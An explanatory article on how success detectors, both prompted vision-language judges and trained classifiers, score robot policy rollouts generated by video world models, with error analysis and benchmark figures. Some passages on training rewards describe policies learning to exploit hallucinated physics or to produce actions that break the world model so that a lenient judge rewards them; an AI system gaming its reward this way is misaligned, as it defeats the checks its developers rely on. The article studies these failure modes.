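# How Success Detectors Judge Generated Video

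## Generated worlds and the models that judge success in them

A video world model is a neural network that predicts what a camera will show next, given what it shows now and what an agent is about to do. In robotics the agent is usually a policy, a program that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Testing a policy on a real robot is slow and expensive, and somebody has to put the objects back after each attempt. Tseng, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Policy Evaluation with Video World Models* that running an unproven policy on a physical machine is also a safety risk. Several research groups have therefore moved part of this work into world models, which generate video of what would happen when the policy acts.

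A success detector is a model that judges from video, in place of a person, whether a policy completed its task. It receives the task description and images from the video, and returns either a verdict of success or failure or a score. Developers built or checked most of these detectors on camera footage or on images from conventional simulators. Generated video differs from both, and results obtained with it are only as reliable as the detector's verdicts.

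### From actions to frames

The world model starts from a real image of the scene and a short sequence of actions, and generates the frames that should follow. The policy takes the newest frame as if it were a camera image and chooses its next actions, the world model generates more frames from those actions, and the cycle repeats. The finished video is called a generated rollout. Formally, the model samples the next image from a learned distribution $p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}, a_{1:t})$, where $o$ stands for the images and $a$ for the actions up to time $t$, and then adds that image to the history for the next step.

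*GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that turns 16 actions into 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds of video, showing views from a front camera and a wrist camera side by side. Fifteen of these chunks make a 12-second rollout, and the model generates every image except the first.

World models of this kind learn from recordings that pair video with the robot's actions. These recordings are expensive to collect, so developers often adapt a general video generator. Tseng and colleagues added an action input to Cosmos-Predict2, a two-billion-parameter video model from Nvidia. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) did the same with Google's Veo 2. Their version generates four camera views as tiles of one picture.

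The weak point is the feedback loop, in which the model continues from frames it generated itself. These frames are never quite right, whereas in ordinary training the model continues from clean, recorded frames. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small error in an object's shape or identity becomes part of the next input, and the model builds on it. *Clean Forcing* (2026) puts the cumulative error over $K$ chunks at $O(K^2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error that each chunk adds. The total grows with $K^2$ because a mistake in the first chunk can disturb all the later ones, a mistake in the second chunk all but one of them, and so on. On that bound, a rollout of twice the length can have four times the total error. *Entropy-Guided k-Guard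 Sampling for Long-Horizon Autoregressive Video Generation* (2026) describes the visible symptoms as flicker, unnatural motion and a gradual drift away from the intended scene.

Developers have ways to slow this down. *WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) adds a little noise during training to the frames from which the model continues, so that it gets practice with imperfect input, and reports rollouts of hundreds of frames without noticeable loss of quality. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) generates frames in blocks, so the model continues from its own output less often. Blocks of nine frames showed the robot arm more accurately than single frames did, but blocks of 19 were less accurate than blocks of nine. Liu and colleagues train their model on its own rollouts, but over 12 seconds it still placed the main object an average of 5.5 pixels from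 its true position, in images 256 pixels wide. Over rollouts of 25.6 seconds, the average error was 14.3 pixels. The longer rollouts also showed harder tasks, so length probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

### Why the verdict needs a model of its own

A conventional robot simulator is a physics engine that stores the position of every object as numbers and draws its images from them. A programmer can determine exactly whether a bowl is on a plate by comparing their coordinates.

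A video world model has no coordinates to compare. It outputs pixels, and no variable inside it is reliably "the bowl". Quevedo and colleagues call the missing reward function one of the major bottlenecks in the use of video generation as a simulator. The verdict has to come from the images, which leads to a pipeline that differs little from one group to the next:

1. An experimenter supplies a starting image and an instruction.
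2. The policy reads both and outputs a short run of actions.
3. The world model generates the frames that follow, and the last of them goes back to the policy. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the time limit.
4. A script picks some of the frames from the finished rollout.
5. The success detector receives these frames together with the instruction and returns a verdict.
6. The experimenter averages the verdicts, or passes them on to a training algorithm.

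In one variant, researchers feed in a recorded sequence of actions instead of letting a policy act, so they already know what those actions did on the robot or in the simulator. In another, a person replaces the detector. Choromanski and colleagues had human evaluators score their eight-second rollouts and left automatic scoring with vision-language models for later. Human scoring is practical for an occasional comparison of policies, but hardly practical for a training run that needs thousands of judgments.

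Researchers most often use the verdicts to rank policies. A policy's estimated success rate is the share of its rollouts judged successful, and researchers hope these estimates put the policies in the same order as real trials would. Choromanski and colleagues compared eight versions of a policy this way, on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Verdicts can also guide a robot while it works. A planner generates a rollout for each of several candidate action sequences, and the robot carries out one whose video is judged to reach the goal.

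Other uses feed the verdict back into the policy. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried two of them in *World-Gymnast*. In the first, the detector filters training data. They ran a policy in the world model, kept the rollouts that a vision-language model judged successful, and mixed these half and half with real demonstrations for further training. In the second, the verdict is the reward for reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error. The algorithm generates eight rollouts from the same starting image and gives each a reward of 1 or 0. It subtracts the group's average from each reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes the actions in rollouts with a positive result more likely. If two of the eight rollouts are judged successful, those two get a weight of about +1.6 and the other six about −0.5. The policy has no other information about what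 counts as success, so wrong verdicts influence it as strongly as correct ones.

### Prompted judges and trained classifiers

Success detectors predate their use on generated video. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023) trained detectors on top of Flamingo, an early model for images and text, and applied them to a simulated playroom, real robot manipulation and everyday video of people. Human raters supplied the labels.

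Researchers now use two kinds of success detector on generated video. One is the vision-language judge, a general model that takes images and text and is prompted to say whether the robot completed the task. Quevedo and colleagues send selected frames and the task description to GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, and Sharma and colleagues use the same model for their rewards. Both use it zero-shot, meaning without training it on the task, so it can be applied to any task that can be described in a sentence. This let Sharma and colleagues train their policy on new instructions, and on scenes where an image editor had added objects, without labelling any examples of success. They also list the judge among their method's limitations, because its hallucinations can mislead the training.

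A reward classifier is a network that learns from labelled examples to output a probability of success. Zhu and colleagues built theirs from VideoMAE, a standard video encoder, with a single linear layer on top. Its positive examples are the final clips of successful real attempts. Its negative examples are earlier clips from those same attempts and any clip from a failed one, so the classifier must learn to distinguish a finished task from one that is only going well. It scores a generated rollout clip by clip and counts the rollout as a success if even one clip scores above a threshold.

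Liu and colleagues use a slightly stricter rule. Their classifier scores 45 windows of eight frames in each 12-second rollout, and the average of the two highest scores must reach the threshold. But neighbouring windows share half their frames, so a single short moment can still produce both high scores. A classifier also needs labelled data, and for each set of simulated tasks they collected 2,000 labelled attempts to train it and another 500 to set the threshold. On the real robot they had 80 attempts per task, with only 15 left for testing, so each wrong verdict shifts the measured accuracy by almost seven percentage points.

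The families differ more in training than in architecture. For *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters on 52,598 records of robot attempts. The model takes an instruction and ten frames, and returns probabilities of success and failure in about a quarter of a second. It is trained as a reward classifier, but it accepts instructions in ordinary language, as a prompted judge does.

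### Counting a detector's mistakes

A success detector can mistake a failure for a success or a success for a failure, and a confusion matrix counts these errors separately. The matrix below shows results for Liu and colleagues' classifier on 500 attempts at LIBERO-Spatial, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The simulator, not a world model, rendered the videos, and it also supplied the true outcomes.

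| True outcome | Verdict: success | Verdict: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 268 | 8 | 276 |
| Failure | 24 | 200 | 224 |
| Total | 292 | 208 | 500 |

The 24 failures that the classifier labelled as successes are false positives. Recall is the share of true successes that it labelled correctly, 268 of 276, or 97.1%. Specificity is the share of true failures that it labelled correctly, 200 of 224, or 89.3%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, 93.2%.

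Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, is nearly the same in this case, at 93.6%, because successes and failures were about equally common. The two measures differ more when a policy is weak. If a policy fails in 95 attempts out of 100, a detector that always answers "failure" has an accuracy of 95%. Its balanced accuracy is only 0.5, the same as a coin toss, because its specificity is perfect but its recall is zero.

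False positives matter most for weak policies too, because these policies produce more failures that the classifier can mistake for successes. In the table, the classifier's errors raise the estimated success rate only from 55.2% to 58.4%. But if the same recall and specificity held for a policy that succeeds one time in ten, its estimated rate would be about 19%, nearly double the true rate.

All these figures depend on the reference label. For the simulator's videos, the label can only be the outcome in the simulator. For a generated video, it could be either what the same actions would really have achieved or what the video shows, and these may differ.

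### How generated frames differ from other footage

The error rates in the table come from rendered video, and there are good reasons to doubt that they apply to generated video. One reason is compression. Many video world models generate a compact code for each frame or group of frames, which a decoder then turns into pixels. Zhu and colleagues replaced the compression stage of their video generator with one that handles each frame separately, because heavy compression across frames distorted the motion and blurred its fine detail. A verdict often depends on fine detail, such as whether the gripper's fingers have closed around a handle or just beside it. Liu and colleagues add that the usual training objective weights every part of the picture equally, so the few pixels around the point of contact contribute very little to it.

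A deeper difference is that a world model has no scene behind its images. A camera films actual objects. An engine draws all its views from a single set of coordinates, so a cup doesn't vanish from one moment to the next, and the wrist and front views are consistent about who is holding it. Nothing in a world model enforces this consistency. Choromanski and colleagues show an object appearing from nowhere while the gripper handles a different one. Quevedo and colleagues show an orange that disappears. In a rollout from Tseng and colleagues, a can is in the gripper in one view and missing from the other.

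Visual realism is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will work. Engine-rendered images often look artificial, with flat textures and simple lighting, but their objects persist. Generated video can look far more like camera footage even when its objects don't persist. A detector trained only on camera and engine footage has had no training examples in which the gripper picks up one bowl and a different bowl ends up on the plate.

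## What counts as success in a generated video

An experimenter tells a robot policy to put a carrot on a plate. In the generated video, the carrot ends up on the plate, and the success detector reports success. On the real robot, the same arm movements would have closed the gripper just beside the carrot, so the detector's verdict is correct for the video but not for the robot.

### Real outcome, depicted outcome and verdict

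Three variables keep the robot, the video and the detector apart. Each equals 1 for success and 0 for failure.

- $S$, the real outcome, is whether the same actions succeed on the robot or in the reference simulator.
- $D$, the depicted outcome, is whether the generated video shows the goal of the task, as a careful human viewer would decide.
- $V$, the verdict, is what the success detector returns.

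In the carrot example, $S=0$, $D=1$ and $V=1$.

A video is visually valid if it contains no impossible event that would void its outcome. If the carrot jumps from the table to the plate between two frames, the video still shows a carrot on a plate, so $D=1$, but it isn't valid. A flickering shadow is just as impossible, but it doesn't affect where the carrot went, so the video remains valid.

People can assess validity without knowing what would really have happened. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an object that rises with the gripper after a missed grasp, which is visibly wrong. In that study, three annotators looked for defects in the robot, the objects and the contact between them. Their agreement on whether a video had any defect was good but not complete, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

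Videos generated from the same actions may show different outcomes, so a judgment of success applies only to the video being judged. *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (2026) gives an example from phone software, where the world model predicts the next screen. The agent had to close a dialog box, and the world model generated two results for the same tap. In one, the dialog stayed open, and the judge gave it −0.8. In the other, the dialog disappeared, and the judge gave it 0.9. Each score fitted the screen that the judge received, but at most one could be right about what the tap would do on the phone.

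When a policy acts inside the world model, $S$ refers to the real outcome of repeating the same actions on the robot. This can differ from the outcome of running the policy on the robot, because the policy reacts to generated frames and may choose different actions when it sees real images. Suppose the world model generates a slip that would not have happened, and the policy opens the gripper to try again. Repeating those actions on the real robot would drop an object that it was holding securely, but the same policy might have succeeded if it had reacted to real images. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts the policy from the same scene in the world model and on the robot and lets each run take its own course, which tests how well the world model predicts the policy's behaviour as a whole.

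People can compare real and depicted outcomes without an automatic detector. In *PiL-World* (2026), judges label the real execution and the generated rollout of each subtask separately, and also mark the frame where the first obvious hallucination appears. The paper compares success rates by taking the difference between the two averages. This difference can be zero even when individual outcomes are depicted wrongly, for example if ten real failures appear as successes and ten real successes appear as failures.

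### Three kinds of false positive

A misreading is a verdict of success on a video that shows failure, so $D=0$ and $V=1$. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) contains a good test for misreadings: ten images from a faucet-opening task in which the robot arm is in nearly the same position as in an expert's successful attempt but hasn't touched the faucet. A judge that relies on the arm's position will accept all ten. Video generation itself doesn't cause misreadings, which also occur on camera footage.

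An impossible success is a video that shows the goal being reached through an event that cannot happen. *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a piece of bread rising although the gripper never touches it, and Tseng and colleagues show an eggplant materialising in the gripper. Both videos show success ($D=1$), but neither is valid. Accepting such a video is a false positive against the real outcome only if the real attempt failed ($S=0$). The same actions may have lifted the real bread, in which case the verdict is correct but based on an impossible event.

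A false prediction is a valid video of a success that would not have happened. In the carrot example, the generated gripper closes on the carrot, but the real one would have missed it. The judge correctly labels the video a success, so $V=D=1$, but $S=0$. *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model* describes this as world models "self-correcting" failures. *WoVR* (2026) attributes hallucinated successes to prediction errors that build up early in long rollouts, so it starts its rollouts close to the critical moments.

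The boundary between an impossible success and a false prediction depends partly on the cameras. A front view may show the carrot rising normally with the gripper, while a wrist view of the same moment shows empty fingers. A judge who sees only the front view could not know that anything was wrong.

### What a perfect judge still gets wrong

These errors combine in a simple way. Every real failure appears in the generated video either as a success or as a failure, so the verdicts of success divide into two groups:

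$$P(V=1\mid S=0)=P(V=1,D=1\mid S=0)+P(V=1,D=0\mid S=0)$$

Writing each joint probability as a product gives

$$P(V=1\mid S=0)=P(D=1\mid S=0)\,P(V=1\mid D=1,S=0)+P(D=0\mid S=0)\,P(V=1\mid D=0,S=0)$$

The factor $P(D=1\mid S=0)$ describes only the world model. It is the share of real failures that the generated video shows as successes, which measures the model's optimism bias. The two factors containing $V$ describe the judge.

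Suppose 100 action sequences fail in reality, but the world model shows 20 of them as successes. A judge that accepts 90% of depicted successes and 10% of depicted failures would accept 18 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80, or 26 in all. A perfect judge of the video would accept only the 20 depicted successes, but it would still be wrong about the real outcome of all 20.

In this example, the total would fall from 26 to 18 if the judge stopped misreading failures. It would also fall to 18 if the judge stayed the same but the world model showed only ten of the real failures as successes. Raising the judge's recall from 0.9 to 1 would increase the total to 28, because the judge would then accept the two false successes it had been missing.

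The same reasoning applies to real successes. Suppose the world model shows 90 of 100 real successes as successes. The judge accepts 81 of those and one of the other ten, so its recall against the real outcome is 0.82. Its specificity against the real outcome is 0.74, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.90 when measured against what the videos show. A developer who tests the judge only against human labels of generated videos would report 0.90, but 0.78 is the figure that measures how well its verdicts match the robot's real outcomes.

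The example assumes that the judge treats all depicted successes alike, but $P(V=1\mid D=1,S=0)$ may be lower than the judge's overall recall because false successes may look odder than true ones. If 12 of the 20 apparent successes contained a visible impossibility, a judge that rejected invalid videos would accept at most eight of them. Those eight would contain no visible impossibility, so reading the frames more accurately would not help the judge reject them. Impossible events may well be common among false successes. *WorldSimProbe* (2026) audited 50 errors in generated contact and found that in all 50 the world model had generated an interaction without physical cause.

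Even when the real outcome, the depicted outcome and the verdict all agree, the video can misrepresent what happened. Zhang and colleagues describe a robot that picks up a cloth and drops it, while in the generated rollout it tries to grasp the basket instead. Both attempts fail, and a correct verdict would be "failure", but a developer who relied on the video would try to fix the wrong fault.

### Three hard cases

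A rule about artifacts has to refer to the task, because the same defect can void the outcome in one task but not in another. If the task is to put the only eggplant into the bowl and the eggplant changes colour on the way, a viewer can still follow it throughout and see where it lands, so $D=1$ despite the change. Shang and colleagues show a block that turns from green to red in the robot's grip, in a task that requires arranging blocks by colour. There, the colour determines where the block should go, so the viewer can no longer tell whether the robot moved the right one.

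Whether a defect in a generated video changes the verdict depends mostly on when it appears. If the instruction was to lift a cup and the cup loses its handle after the robot has lifted it, the robot has still succeeded. If the instruction was to hang the cup on a hook by its handle, the same defect leaves nothing in the video that could count as success. And if the handle vanishes before the gripper reaches it, the policy may fail because of the defect rather than its own actions. Tseng and colleagues show a square nut whose handle disappears in this way. A judge that answers "failure" has read that video correctly, but the same policy might have succeeded with a real nut.

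The hardest case is a video whose last frame is right although the robot never touched the object. By the definitions above, it has $D=1$ and is invalid. A detector that sees only the last frame cannot distinguish it from a proper success. Requiring visible contact solves this only if the detector can recognise contact. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested how well vision-language models classify robot attempts. When the gripper touched nothing, the models often classified the attempt as one where the gripper made contact and tried to grasp something. Google's Gemini 3.1 did so more than half the time.

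### Three prompts, three rules

The developers of a vision-language judge write its rule on artifacts into the prompt. Three published prompts have very different rules.

Tseng and colleagues use the strictest definition of success. They give Gemini 2.5 Pro success and failure criteria for each task, and a rollout succeeds only if it meets every success criterion and no failure criterion. For the simulated tasks, the failure criteria include blurred outlines, an object that isn't visible throughout, and disagreement between the two camera views. For the real-robot tasks, they include movement without contact and any change in the object's shape or colour. Some failure criteria clearly come from particular rollouts, such as an eggplant that turns into a carrot or a cup whose handle disappears.

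Sharma and colleagues use a two-line rubric: 0 if the robot did not complete the instruction, and 1 if it did. They mention artifacts only in a closing note, where they explain that a video prediction model made the video, so "it may contain some artifacts due to the video model capacity". They don't tell the judge how to treat these artifacts. The context suggests leniency, but a judge could also take the note as a reason for suspicion.

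Shang and colleagues give the judge five frames from a correct execution of the task as a reference, along with five from the generated rollout. Each set contains the first frame, the last and three in between. The judge must check that the robot used the right arm, then compare the final frames, then decide whether the motion as a whole fits the instruction. The prompt lists "Visual hallucinations from world model rendering (object deformation, color shifts)" among the tolerable differences. The rollout fails if its final frame differs significantly from the reference or if the robot handles the wrong object. The prompt does not require contact.

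| Case | Tseng and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues | Shang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object changes colour but lands in the bowl | Failure, under the real-robot criteria | Left to the judge | Success |
| Cup loses its handle after the lift | Unclear, because two criteria conflict | Left to the judge | Success, if the cup is still raised at the end |
| Last frame right, object never touched | Failure | Left to the judge | Success, if the arm's motion looks right |

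The conflict in the second row comes from an instruction to ignore everything after the task is complete. The cup passes under that instruction but fails the criterion about missing handles. Tseng and colleagues found that their judge sometimes took later frames into account anyway.

### Each rule is a different reward

The strict rule rewards a success only if the video is clean. The main argument for it is that a broken video is poor evidence of anything, and accepting broken videos means counting impossible successes. This matters most in training, where a policy can learn to produce whatever the judge accepts. Sharma and colleagues themselves warn of policies that exploit hallucinated physics.

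The argument against the strict rule, which fails any video with defects, is that it penalizes the policy for the world model's faults. Suppose two policies each reach the goal in 60% of their rollouts, but the faster one's videos break down in 30% of cases and the slower one's in 10%. If defects are equally common in successes and failures, the strict rule gives the faster policy a success rate of 42% and the slower one 54%. Training under this rule would encourage a policy to move in ways that the world model draws well, whether or not they suit the robot. Some of the criteria are also too broad. For example, a can that drops behind the wall of a bin isn't "always visible", although a real can would also disappear from view.

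A strict judge also rejects some true successes when the video is sound. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports an experiment on demonstration clips of a robot moving a can. With a generic instruction, a zero-shot judge accepted 26.1% of the failures. After researchers optimised the wording on three demonstrations, it accepted none of the failures, but only 68.8% of the successes.

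Shang and colleagues' reference rule rewards a final scene that looks like the right one. It separates image quality from the robot's behaviour, and it gives the judge a picture of the goal as well as a sentence describing it. There is weak evidence that pictures help. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* found that a judge became much more accurate when it was also given the first frame and the successful last frame of an expert's attempt, but the test used only 20 images, all from the faucet task.

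Comparison requires a reference, but developers who invent new instructions or add objects to a scene usually have no recording of the correct result. A reference also shows only one way to finish, so the detector may fail a policy that puts the bowl at the other end of the shelf. More seriously, comparing final frames does little to catch cases where an object reached its place without the robot's help. Shang and colleagues have a second model rate the physical plausibility of generated interactions from 1 to 5, but they use that score for video quality and leave it out of the success prompt. Allowing for "object deformation" is also risky when the task is to fold a cloth, because the cloth's shape is the outcome.

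The short note that Sharma and colleagues use needs neither a reference nor a list of criteria, and it reduces the risk that a judge rejects every generated video for looking generated. But it leaves the reward undefined. In all three hard cases, the answer depends on how GPT-4o interprets the note, and another model, or a later version of GPT-4o, could interpret it differently. When they evaluate finished policies, Sharma and colleagues use the majority of five judgments per rollout. This evens out random variation, but if the note consistently leads the judge to accept jumps, all five judgments will be wrong.

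Zhang and colleagues add a third verdict, "unjudgeable", to yes and no, and tell the judge to ignore artifacts unless they prevent it from assessing the outcome. Completion counts even if the scene changes afterwards, which settles the case of the cup. However, the judge must not consider whether the procedure was proper, so a rollout can pass even if nothing touched the object. Experimenters also still have to decide how to count unjudgeable rollouts. If 50 of 100 rollouts are successes, 30 are failures and 20 are unjudgeable, the success rate is 62.5% with the unjudgeable ones left out, and anywhere from 50% to 70% depending on how many of them would have been successes. Reporting that range is more honest than hiding the uncertainty with a prompt that makes the judge choose yes or no.

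Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, object that a binary score doesn't separate the policy's failures from the world model's. If the robot picks up the right object and the object then disappears, the score is the same as if the robot had done nothing. Their judge scores each rollout from 0 to 5. A 5 requires a clear view of the robot interacting with the object, confirmed over neighbouring frames. A rollout that breaks down gets a higher score the further the robot had got. Across eight policies, the rank correlation with a real-robot leaderboard was 0.970 for these scores and 0.922 for plain success rates. With so few policies, that difference amounts to a few changes in rank.

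With partial credit, a rollout that breaks down at the moment of contact gets three points, while one that stays coherent but shows the robot approaching the object and failing to interact with it gets two. This makes some sense for comparing finished policies, since the first robot at least reached its target. But using these scores as a training reward would reinforce actions that break the world model.

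Training allows a third option besides strict and lenient judging. Under the group-based method of Sharma and colleagues, a good rollout that a strict judge rejects for a flicker gets the same negative weight as a real failure, so the policy learns to avoid something that works. A lenient judge makes the opposite mistake by rewarding impossible successes. The third option, leaving invalid rollouts out of the update, would avoid both mistakes but require generating more rollouts.

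*HaWMPO* (2026) takes a more gradual approach and adjusts the reward by an estimate of how far each eight-frame chunk can be trusted. A separate model makes this estimate from the generated frames, the rollout's first image, the current image and the robot's actions. It was trained on recorded actions whose real results were known, with targets based on four measures of similarity, consistency and image quality. Because it receives the actions, it could in principle mark down a false prediction, which a judge given only the video cannot do. But its targets average over whole images, so they may barely reflect an error that changes little of the picture, such as a gripper closing one centimetre beside a carrot.

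## How reliable the judges are on camera and engine-rendered footage

Recorded footage shows what happened, so the depicted outcome almost always matches the real one. They differ only when something hides the decisive moment from the camera. Nearly every wrong verdict is therefore the detector's error, and tests on such footage give a baseline for measuring any loss of accuracy on generated video.

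In *FailBench*, the broadest test, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) collected 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources, 12 filmed on real robots and two simulated. They kept the original outcome labels, but checked about a quarter of the attempts by hand and replaced any whose label was wrong or ambiguous. About three quarters of the 1,176 failures were unintended and happened while a policy or a person was controlling the robot. Most of the rest were staged or made by editing a recording of a success.

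Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 detectors: six general vision-language models, two models trained for robotics and five fine-tuned to detect failures. Each received the instruction and either the video or still frames. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77 over the 13 sources that contain both successes and failures. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 scored 0.75, and GPT-4o scored 0.69. Quevedo and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues both use GPT-4o as their judge.

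Engine-rendered footage was hardly easier to judge than camera footage, with an average difference of 1.3 percentage points. The detectors ranked almost identically on both, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Flat textures and simple lighting don't seem to make the detectors much less reliable, although two simulated sources are a small sample.

### Movement is easier to judge than contact

Scores varied far more between sources than between camera and engine. The table gives balanced accuracy for seven of the sources.

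| Source | What it contains | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4o | Mean of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFAC | Deliberate mistakes by a person driving the arm | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| PhAIL | A policy moving items between bins; most failures are timeouts | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| UR5-Fail | A policy picking, placing and pushing | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| RoboArena | Policies that failed a quarter or half of the way through | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
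| SimplerEnv | Policies for a Google robot, in simulation | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| RH20T | People driving seven kinds of robot setup | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| REASSEMBLE | People driving an arm to assemble and take apart small parts | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

On REASSEMBLE, no detector scored above 0.60. In a rerun with more deterministic settings, Gemma 4 reached 0.61, or 0.65 when everything outside the relevant part of the picture was blacked out. With only 124 attempts, the margin of error is roughly nine points either way, so these scores are hard to tell apart, and none is far above chance.

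Navasardyan and colleagues attribute the difficulty to contact. Their impression, from reading a small share of the errors rather than counting them, is that detectors mostly detected when the robot had moved the wrong object but mostly missed grippers that closed on nothing and grasps that slipped. This fits the finding in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* that models often report contact where there was none. It is also plausible because a peg that is not quite in its hole may differ from a fully inserted one by a few dozen pixels.

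More camera views don't necessarily make the judges more accurate. In one UR5-Fail attempt, some grapes appear to be between the gripper's jaws in one view, but the other two show them still on the table. Gemma 4 received all three views and answered "success". REASSEMBLE, the hardest source, also has three views, while RoboFAC, the easiest, has one.

Cropping helps somewhat. Given four frames and the instruction, a model drew a rectangle around the region that would show whether the task had succeeded, and the judge then received only that region. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. The gain was almost 11 points on SimplerEnv but only about two on REASSEMBLE. A majority vote of the three strongest detectors was little better than the best one alone, and on assembly it scored 0.55.

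The paper's abstract describes a systematic bias towards "success" when the evidence is ambiguous. The support for this is weak and comes mainly from the written reasoning of Gemma 4, which often expressed doubt but accepted the attempt anyway. In one case it reported an apple in a bowl that was empty in every later frame. However, two of the fine-tuned detectors had the opposite bias and answered "failure" to almost everything.

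### Specialised detectors lose their advantage on unfamiliar robots

Fine-tuning on robot failures is one possible remedy. Navasardyan and colleagues compared each of the five fine-tuned detectors with the general model it was built from, using the same prompt and frames.

| Fine-tuned detector | Balanced accuracy | Its base model |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
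| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

All five judges did worse than their base models. Guardian came close only because the test included two sources from its own developers. On the other 11 sources, it scored 0.596, while its base model scored 0.639.

Published scores had hidden the problem in at least one case. RoboFAC-7B's published accuracy was 80.6% on a test set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures. On FailBench's balanced sample from the same source, the detector caught all 30 failures but accepted only two of the 30 successes. At those rates, it would score about 81% on the original test set, so the published figure is what one would expect from a detector that nearly always answers "failure".

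Specialised training helped RoboJev, which Chen released in October 2026, judge attempts by a familiar robot. On 268 held-out attempts with the SO-101, a low-cost arm included in its training data, RoboJev reached 95.2% balanced accuracy, compared with 88.1% for its base model on the same frames. On 459 attempts from labs and robots absent from its robot training, it reached 78.2%, slightly below the base model's 79.4%. Its probabilities were also less reliable on these attempts, and it often scored successful ones too low. A developer who moves such a detector to a new setting therefore needs some labelled examples from that setting to choose the threshold.

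Frontier models did about as well as RoboJev without training on the task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, given only four frames per attempt, scored 93.3% on the SO-101 and 77.8% on the unfamiliar robots. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.9% and 73.9%. On the 80 SO-101 attempts at two tasks that RoboJev wasn't trained on, Astra scored 96.3% and RoboJev 92.5%. The comparison isn't fully independent, because Astra and Opus helped label some of RoboJev's training data and Chen had inspected the test sets during development.

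RoboJev's results also support showing the judge more than the end of the attempt. The judge's AUROC on the unfamiliar robots fell from 0.890 to 0.776 when it was given only the final frame. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so the drop does not depend on the choice of threshold.

### Two world-model papers that checked their judge

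Most developers who use a vision-language judge in a world model don't report how often it is wrong. Two groups checked this, both using recorded videos.

*WorldGym* (Quevedo et al., 2026) tested GPT-4o on simulated attempts from LIBERO-Object and on camera footage from RT-1, a Google robot dataset. *OSCAR* (Wu and Gao, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 100 real clips from RoboArena, a project in which several laboratories run and score the same policies. Half of the clips were successes. GPT-5 received 32 frames from each clip along with the instruction, and it agreed with the human label on 78 clips.

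| Judge and footage | Successes accepted | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, LIBERO-Object | 95% | Very few |
| GPT-4o, RT-1 | 81% | About 3% |
| GPT-5, RoboArena | 66% | 10% |

The 3% false positive rate is an inference. Navasardyan and colleagues cite a balanced accuracy of 0.89 for the RT-1 test, which, combined with a recall of 0.81, implies a specificity of about 0.97.

Both judges were more likely to miss a success than to invent one. Part of the reason may be the prompt. Wu and Gao told GPT-5 to answer 1 only if the task was "fully completed as described", which discourages generous verdicts. They conclude that the judge under-reports success rather than inflating it, but this depends on the policy. With a recall of 0.66 and a specificity of 0.90, a policy with true success rate $p$ gets an estimated rate of

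$$0.66p + 0.10(1-p) = 0.10 + 0.56p$$

which is above $p$ whenever $p$ is below about 23%. A policy that succeeds half the time would appear to succeed 38% of the time, while one that succeeds in 5% of attempts would appear to succeed in about 13%. The rates themselves are uncertain too. Five accepted failures out of 50 are compatible with a true false-positive rate anywhere from about 4% to 21%.

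Having checked their judges on recordings, both groups applied them to generated rollouts. Wu and Gao scored 455 of these, from seven policies in 65 scenes. To carry the measured error rates over, one has to assume that

$$P(V=1\mid D=d,\ \text{generated})=P(V=1\mid D=d,\ \text{recorded})$$

for both depicted failures ($d=0$) and depicted successes ($d=1$). Neither check tests this. It could be false because artifacts mislead the judge. It could also be false if the judge reads generated frames perfectly well but the world model produces a different mix of failures, with more of the unclear contacts that are hard even on camera. Quevedo and colleagues attribute their inflated estimates for noisy policies to hallucinated successes in the world model, and that explanation relies on the judge still making few false positives on generated frames.

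### When the same evidence comes in a different form

A judge's error rates may depend on how the experimenter presents the frames. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with GridWM-Judge, a benchmark set in a simple simulated world where an agent moves across a board of squares, opens doors and picks up objects. The judge sees a storyboard of each run. The benchmark pairs every successful run with a failed one, made by changing one thing in the world and replaying the same actions. A good judge accepts the original and rejects the altered run.

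The storyboard format made a large difference for some models. GPT-4o accepted 28% of the successes when the storyboard was a single composite image, and 78% when the frames were separate images. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from none to 61%, while Gemini 3 Flash barely changed, from 72% to 67%. GPT-5.4 accepted only 6% in both formats, which made it almost useless as a judge. Qwen3-32B accepted every composite storyboard, including all the failures.

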